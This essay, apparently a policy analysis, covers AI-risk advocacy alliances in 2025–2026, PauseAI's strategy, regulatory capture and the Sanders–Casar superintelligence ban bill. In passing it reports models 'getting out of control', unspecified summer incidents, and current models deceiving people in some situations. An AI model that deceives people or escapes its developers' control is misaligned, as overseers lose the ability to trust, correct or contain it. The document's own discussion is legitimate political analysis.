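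Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies, and that SB 53's main duties apply only to companies earning more than $500 million a year. This is a good answer to the claim that the law protects Anthropic from start-ups, but a weaker one to the suggestion that Anthropic gains an advantage over large rivals who spend less on safety.

The behaviour of the other companies is also evidence against a general conspiracy. If safety rules benefited the leading developers, OpenAI, Google and Meta would have had little reason to oppose SB 1047, and OpenAI's president would hardly have given $25 million to a network that wants lighter rules. The industry is divided, and each company seems to support the rules that would burden it least.

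AI-risk groups could be sincere and still help Anthropic by accident, as Yandle's Baptists helped the bootleggers. The best protection against this is to examine what a law would do. A $10 million licence would favour established companies even if its proponents had no ties to them. Even if Anthropic had drafted it, a reporting duty limited to the largest developers would not shut out a start-up. The pause that PauseAI wants would stop Anthropic from training its next model, so capture is an unlikely explanation for that demand. But a pause could still preserve the leading companies' advantage over smaller competitors if those companies could keep selling their existing models.

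## Alliances with movements that have other worries about AI

A group that fears AI existential risk can make a narrow demand, such as a worldwide halt to training frontier AI, that mostly appeals to people who share that fear. It can also form a broad alliance with people who worry about jobs, children, art, surveillance or data centres. More people hold these worries strongly enough to act on them, as November's local votes against data centres showed.

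The drawback of a broad alliance is that a politician may be able to satisfy most of its members without making extinction any less likely. Suppose 1,000 people in a small city protest against AI, of whom 800 want to stop a data centre and 200 want to stop superintelligence. If the council rejects the data centre, the 800 have what they wanted and can stop protesting. The company builds it in another state, and the 200 have lost most of their allies. The White House's plan to preempt state AI laws offered a similar bargain nationally, since it spared laws on child safety but not those on catastrophic risk.

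The risk a group takes by joining an alliance depends partly on what its partners agree to. Since October 2025, AI-risk groups have taken part in four large alliances with very different terms.

| Alliance | Members | Shared demand | Left out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Scientists, politicians, broadcasters and others, signing as individuals | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Who would enforce the ban, and any remedy for present harms | Bills for a ban in Britain and the US, with no proven link |
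| London march, February 2026 | PauseAI, Pull the Plug, Assemble and others | Slow down AI, with company heads publicly supporting a pause | Any specific law, and any order of priority among the marchers' worries | Separate marches later in the year |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 42 organisations, including unions, churches and AI-risk groups | Human control over AI, with a long list of protections | Which protections matter most | No known law |
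| National Walkout to Freeze AI, October 2026 | Irreplaceable and 22 partner groups | A freeze on new AI development | What exactly companies would have to freeze | Local news coverage, but no freeze |

### One demand, many reasons

The Future of Life Institute organised the superintelligence statement. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, and so did Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

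A short introduction lists several reasons for concern, from people becoming economically obsolete to the loss of civil liberties and human extinction. Signatories could therefore disagree about why superintelligence was dangerous, as long as they wanted to ban it. The campaign against landmines recruited its members in the same way. Someone who signed because they worried about jobs still asked for something that would reduce the risk of extinction.

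The statement was also easier to sign because it was short. It doesn't specify which government would impose the ban, how inspectors would recognise a forbidden system or how many scientists make a consensus. Even so, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, were not among its initial signatories. The 2023 statement called the danger a priority, but a ban would have stopped work their companies were doing.

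The signatories signed as individuals and did not commit any organisation to further work, so they are not a coalition in the strict sense. Eleven months after the statement, politicians in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence. The statement may have made the bills easier to introduce by showing that the idea had well-known supporters on the left and right. But ControlAI was already lobbying for a ban in Britain, and the American sponsors mostly cited the incidents of that summer.

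### The London march

The organisers of the London march made the participants' differences part of their message. "We do not agree on everything," Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the crowd outside Google DeepMind, before arguing that people with such different concerns had all decided AI should slow down. Transformer reported that the guest speakers covered a wide range of subjects. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a legal case against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI.

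The marchers' own solutions varied just as much. A musician wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. Three picture-book authors and illustrators were angry that companies had copied artists' work. Many brought up data centres and water, perhaps because the environmental group Global Action Plan supported the march and was coordinating protests against data centres that weekend.

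The alliance had agreed that AI should slow down, but laws that did nothing about superintelligence would have satisfied some of its members. For example, a licensing scheme for legitimate uses could get rid of joke images and still let a company train a much more powerful model for medical research. Pull the Plug's citizens' assemblies could also decide that AI development should continue.

The march reached people PauseAI might not have found on its own. The marchers Transformer's reporter asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon hadn't been following it, even though it had dominated AI news that week. The event ended with small group discussions where PauseAI's volunteers could explain their own worry to newcomers, but it is unknown how many newcomers changed their minds.

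By the end of the year, the two main partners were organising separate marches. They may still have supported each other's events, but the February alliance doesn't seem to have become a permanent campaign with an agreed demand.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Unlike the march, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has a detailed text that organisations endorsed. It covers human control over AI, concentration of power, protection of children and families, personal liberty and the legal responsibility of companies. It also calls for a ban on superintelligence, on terms similar to those in the October statement.

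The endorsers are unusually varied. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank popular with social conservatives. FLI, ControlAI, PauseAI and the Alliance for Secure AI are also endorsers.

The declaration's long list of demands covers each partner's worry, and the AI-risk groups kept their call for a ban. But an endorsement shows little about which demands an organisation would use money or political favours to pursue. If Congress offered strong rules on chatbots for children and nothing on superintelligence, the parents' groups could reasonably accept, and PauseAI could not use the declaration to stop them.

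Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, which both endorsed the declaration, also joined the 2026 lawsuit against five AI companies. The lawsuit had far fewer partners than the declaration and made a much more specific demand. The declaration may have helped such organisations find each other, though they could also have met through earlier work in Washington.

### The walkout of 20 October

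Irreplaceable chose a simpler slogan, "Freeze AI Now", for its national walkout. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* put extinction warnings first, quoting Jacob Coxon, Sam Altman and other people who had worked on the technology. It then accused AI companies of destroying jobs, harming the climate and surveilling communities. Partners included National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race.

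The freeze was meant to last until the public had more say over AI, a share in its economic benefits and stronger safety protections, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. These conditions are vaguer than the October statement's. A government could meet them with a public consultation, a tax and a testing agency, and companies could then resume building superintelligence.

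Local organisers' concerns were further from extinction. At Florida A&M University, students concentrated on surveillance. In Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*, the organiser of a rally outside Colorado's utilities regulator wanted a state moratorium and restrictions on data centres. An engineering student at another Colorado walkout was worried about cheating, jobs and the climate. In Boston, the president of the state teachers' association asked for "Schools, not screens", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). Schools could meet that demand without a freeze by any AI company.

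In San Francisco, where Stop the AI Race took part, KQED reported a sign outside OpenAI's office reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers". The national text and the partners' local messages shared little beyond the word "freeze", so a legislator who learned about the walkout from local television might not have connected it with extinction.

Local reports are numerous enough to show that Irreplaceable organised a national event, but no national headcount is known. No lawmaker is known to have changed position because of it, and Congress had not passed a freeze by early December.

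The walkout's publicity also exaggerated what the protest it was modelled on had achieved. Irreplaceable told supporters that a million people filled Central Park in 1982 to demand a nuclear freeze, and that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink", but the freeze never happened.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas went much further than any of these alliances by putting a ban on superintelligence in a bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

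The bill was introduced in the Senate on 23 September, as S. 5493, and in the House on 24 September, as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) says Sanders introduced it on 3 September, but on that day Sen. Bernie Sanders's office still described it as "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The Standard's dates are the ones to use, since a bill gets its number when a member introduces it. In November both versions were still in committee, so the bill is on the third step of the policy ladder.

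#### Definition

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence during those three weeks. Their first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. A ban on systems that match people might therefore have covered a product that customers were already starting to use.

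The press release of 23 September, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, says instead that the system must exceed human performance across "most domains". This still covers more systems than the usual threshold of "nearly all" cognitive tasks. A system that beat people at 60% of tasks could arguably fall under the ban, although there is no agreed list of tasks from which to calculate the percentage.

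A system also counts as superintelligence if it can destroy or disempower humanity, even if it is no better than people at most things. This covers the danger more directly but would be as hard to enforce as the definition in Alex Sobel's British bill.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists a system's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify its own functions. Today's models can already deceive people in some situations, so this provision could affect existing products much sooner than the ban on superintelligence itself, depending on how officials interpreted the wording.

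#### Pause and penalties

The pause would apply to AI trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or release any that were not yet public. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the pause's threshold each year.

The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Companies would then submit a plan before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The president and the Senate would largely determine how long the pause lasted. An administration that disliked the pause could staff the department quickly and issue weak rules, while a long dispute over appointments could make the pause last for years. A stricter bill would also specify what the rules had to achieve before the pause could end.

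People who recklessly broke some provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from working in the industry for ten years. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) explains that the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals acting on their own. Companies could lose their assets, and the government could force them to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". These penalties are much heavier than SB 53's, so AI companies would have far more reason to fight this bill.

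#### Backers and authors

Almost all the bill's known political support comes from the left. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was an original House sponsor. Several current employees of AI companies also endorsed the bill. One of them, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

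Sanders has some allies on the right, but they don't agree with him on everything in the bill. He and Bannon both oppose data centres, and they attended the same AI conference the week before Sanders introduced the bill. Bannon had also signed the October 2025 statement, but signing it did not mean he endorsed a new federal department with the power to close companies. No Republican in Congress is known to have sponsored the bill.

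Support for a slogan can shrink when politicians turn it into legislation. The Alliance for Secure AI endorsed the Pro-Human declaration in March, but in September its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, stopped short of backing Sanders and Casar's ban. He said the two deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". ControlAI's support in Britain shrank in much the same way.

No advocacy group is known to have written the bill. Its test of whether a system could disempower humanity resembles the definition in ControlAI's British bill, and ControlAI was working with foreign legislators at the time. But the idea in both bills could have come from years of writing about AI risk, and the wording is not close enough to prove that one was based on the other.

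An earlier bill from Senator Bernie Sanders provides slightly better evidence that AI-risk groups influenced him. In March 2026 he proposed to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, supported the proposal by quoting the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. The letter had failed to persuade the laboratories, but three years later Sanders's office used it to argue for a different policy. The office also quoted warnings from the heads of AI companies, so the letter was only one of its sources.

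By September, Sanders's office was basing its case for the ban mainly on the summer's incidents and on promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop if they couldn't operate safely. This suggests that those incidents and promises did more to shape the public case than any single campaign did.

### Will policy drift towards art and water?

Critics within the AI safety field have long warned PauseAI against uniting everyone who dislikes AI. They point out that governments can regulate AI in many unrelated ways, so the policies a mixed alliance most easily agrees on may have nothing to do with extinction. The usual example is rules on image generators, which could help illustrators but may not cover the systems campaigners fear most, those that write code and carry out research.

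Some of these policies could make the problem worse. If a copyright law required developers to pay for all their training material, Google could afford it more easily than a small research group could. The law might concentrate the technology in a few large companies without slowing them much.

Data centres are a harder case because frontier AI needs enormous computing power. A national moratorium like the one Sanders proposed in March could slow the largest developers even if its supporters cared only about electricity bills. His moratorium was also supposed to last until Congress passed a law on AI's dangers, which would give companies a reason to accept such a law. But companies could keep improving their models on the computers they already own, or build data centres abroad. A moratorium in Colorado alone, as the Denver organiser wanted, would mostly move construction to another state.

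For this reason, an AI-risk group has to judge a shared demand by its effect on frontier developers, whatever its partners' motives. Limits on total computing power would constrain these developers much more than limits on water use, since a company could meet a water limit by changing its cooling system.

AI-risk groups can also influence what their allies campaign on. Food & Water Watch is an environmental group that had little to do with existential risk before 2026. Yet *Congress*, its petition for the Sanders and Casar bill, opens with scientists' estimate of a greater than 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity. The short appeal doesn't mention water. This is about as good a result as an AI-risk group could hope for from an alliance, though one petition doesn't show what the organisation will prioritise when it lobbies.

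Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that someone who worries about AI's water use can come to fear superintelligence without giving up that concern. But an alliance can press only a few demands at once.

### Members who joined for other reasons

The same problem exists inside single organisations. A founding director of PauseAI Australia has estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in their other grievances about AI. This is one volunteer's impression, not a survey, but he was defending PauseAI at the time and had little reason to exaggerate.

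The Australian chapter accepts volunteers with any worry about AI, but when they talk to politicians and journalists, it tries to bring the conversation back to extinction. If someone asks about data centres, they stick to the facts and then return to the main subject. A sympathetic safety researcher who read this account said it was quite different from what he had seen of PauseAI in Britain.

This method depends on experienced people being present, so it works for a meeting with one member of parliament but not for a march, where each participant can carry a sign and talk to a reporter. Journalists may also find the other worries more interesting. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* begins with Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who paused her astrophysics degree because she thinks AI could cause extinction within two years. A few paragraphs later, Huck writes "Forget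 killer robots" and turns to job losses.

A large share of members with other worries doesn't necessarily harm a group, because they still attend events and write to their representatives. Some may come to care about extinction after a year of hearing about it, while others may leave if the group refuses to campaign against their local data centre. PauseAI could measure how often each happens by asking new members their main worry and surveying the same people a year later.

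### Who controls the public anger?

Some critics fear that AI-risk groups will gather public support and then lose control of it. Experienced politicians or companies could use the public's anger for their own purposes, and few supporters would notice. For example, Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to restrain the railways, and some historians think the railways later used it to limit competition among themselves.

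In the AI version of this argument, a movement first persuades governments that nobody should build dangerous AI without permission. The leading companies then set up a respectable self-regulatory body and win it a seat on the panel that grants permission. The panel blocks their smaller rivals, while the companies continue their own work and call it safety research. A treaty could contain the same exception for safety research.

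Signs of the first stage of this appeared in September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies promised at the White House to "self-police". Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* notes that the promise followed news of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models getting out of control. The companies may have been sincere, but their promise also let the president respond to public concern without placing legal limits on them.

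A captured regulator could still be safer than none, because fewer companies would be racing. But the surviving companies would also be richer and better connected, which could make it harder to pass a real limit later. The risk of takeover is a reason to decide in advance which compromises to refuse, but not a good reason to do nothing, since experienced politicians can exploit public anger about AI whether or not PauseAI exists.

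In June 2026, for example, Sanders proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to finance a public wealth fund. Tom's Hardware reports that the plan would pay every American a $1,000 dividend. The walkout's organisers also asked for a public share in AI's economic benefits. Both ideas appeal to people who fear that billionaires will take all the profits. But a voter who gets money from AI companies has a new reason to want them to grow, so the policy could weaken support for the pause that Sanders also wants.

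PauseAI's leaders argue that a clear demand offers some protection, because supporters who know what they asked for can recognise a substitute. They also distinguish an organised movement from a crowd united only by anger. Allies from older movements can help supporters recognise substitutes. When an Australian volunteer suggested guidelines for ethical investment in AI, a representative of another chapter who had worked on climate change warned within minutes that companies could misuse them, and gave examples of greenwashing. A group of only AI researchers might have taken longer to see the problem.

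### Becoming a partisan issue

AI existential risk has so far not been a partisan issue in the United States, but the most ambitious bill on it, from Sanders and Casar, may be changing that. They want the bill to be a top priority for Democrats, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The day after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Ansari called for the party to put a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda "on day 1". Trump had already told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

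The alliances changed in a similar way. The Pro-Human declaration had endorsers from the religious right as well as the left. By mid-October, Irreplaceable had listed 22 partners for the walkout, and only three of them, Public Citizen, UltraViolet and Evitable, had endorsed the declaration. The rest were mostly progressive groups, such as Women's March and Schools Drop ICE, and no well-known conservative organisation took part. A Republican who shared the organisers' fear of superintelligence would have had to march with people who opposed most of her other political views.

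Allying with a movement over a particular worry about AI can also align a campaign with one political party. In an AP-NORC poll, the share of Americans who were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41% to 53% in a year, and Democrats accounted for much of the increase. A campaign built on that concern would therefore tend to gain support mainly among Democrats. Arguments about children, religion or national security might recruit more Republicans, but could put off some progressive partners.

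Partisanship would make legislation harder to pass in the next Congress, where Democrats can't pass most bills alone. The efforts that defeated federal preemption also needed Republican support, and Republicans would gain little from helping a cause that voters associated with Sanders.

Supporters of the bill can reply that a cause sometimes needs the backing of a party, as the Tea Party's did. If Democrats adopted a pause and won the presidency in 2028, they could achieve more than bipartisan statements would in ten years. But the next Republican president could reverse the pause, and a treaty with China would probably have to survive several changes of government. Britain's climate law had a much safer start because parties competed to support it in 2006.

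Voters don't yet seem as divided as politicians. In Politico's September poll, slightly more of Trump's 2024 voters favoured a pause than wanted to carry on, although he opposes one. The critics will have been right about partisanship if that support falls sharply by the next election while Democratic support rises.

### PauseAI's safeguards

PauseAI protects itself against these dangers mainly through its founding documents, which act as a charter, and a brand licence that it can revoke. It also aims to be nonpartisan. If a chapter began to campaign for a party, or replaced its call for a pause with a call for rules on image generators, the international organisation could stop it from using the PauseAI name.

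PauseAI is not known to have revoked a chapter's licence for changing its message. The closest case came in September 2026, when it withdrew its endorsement of the leadership of PauseAI US, showing that it was willing to disown former partners in public. But that dispute was about the American leaders' conduct, not about dilution or a takeover.

The charter also does more to stop chapters from contradicting the organisation's message than to stop them from leaving parts of it out. A chapter that talks about jobs at every event and never mentions extinction hasn't necessarily broken any rule. One marcher in London complained that a PauseAI speaker had talked about jobs without mentioning extinction. The centre could require chapters to call for a pause and explain why at every event they organise, but this might make it harder to find partners.

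None of these rules bind the partners. PauseAI can't revoke Pull the Plug's name or edit Irreplaceable's website. Its main protections in an alliance are the wording it negotiates before joining and its freedom to leave if the others abandon that wording.

PauseAI will find it harder to stay nonpartisan now that a mostly Democratic bill contains something close to its own demand. If it campaigns for the bill, Republicans may see the group as aligned with Democrats, but if it stays away, it will miss the chance to support the most direct attempt yet to make a pause American law. PauseAI could reduce the problem by endorsing the pause itself, whoever proposes it, and using its first meetings to look for a Republican sponsor.
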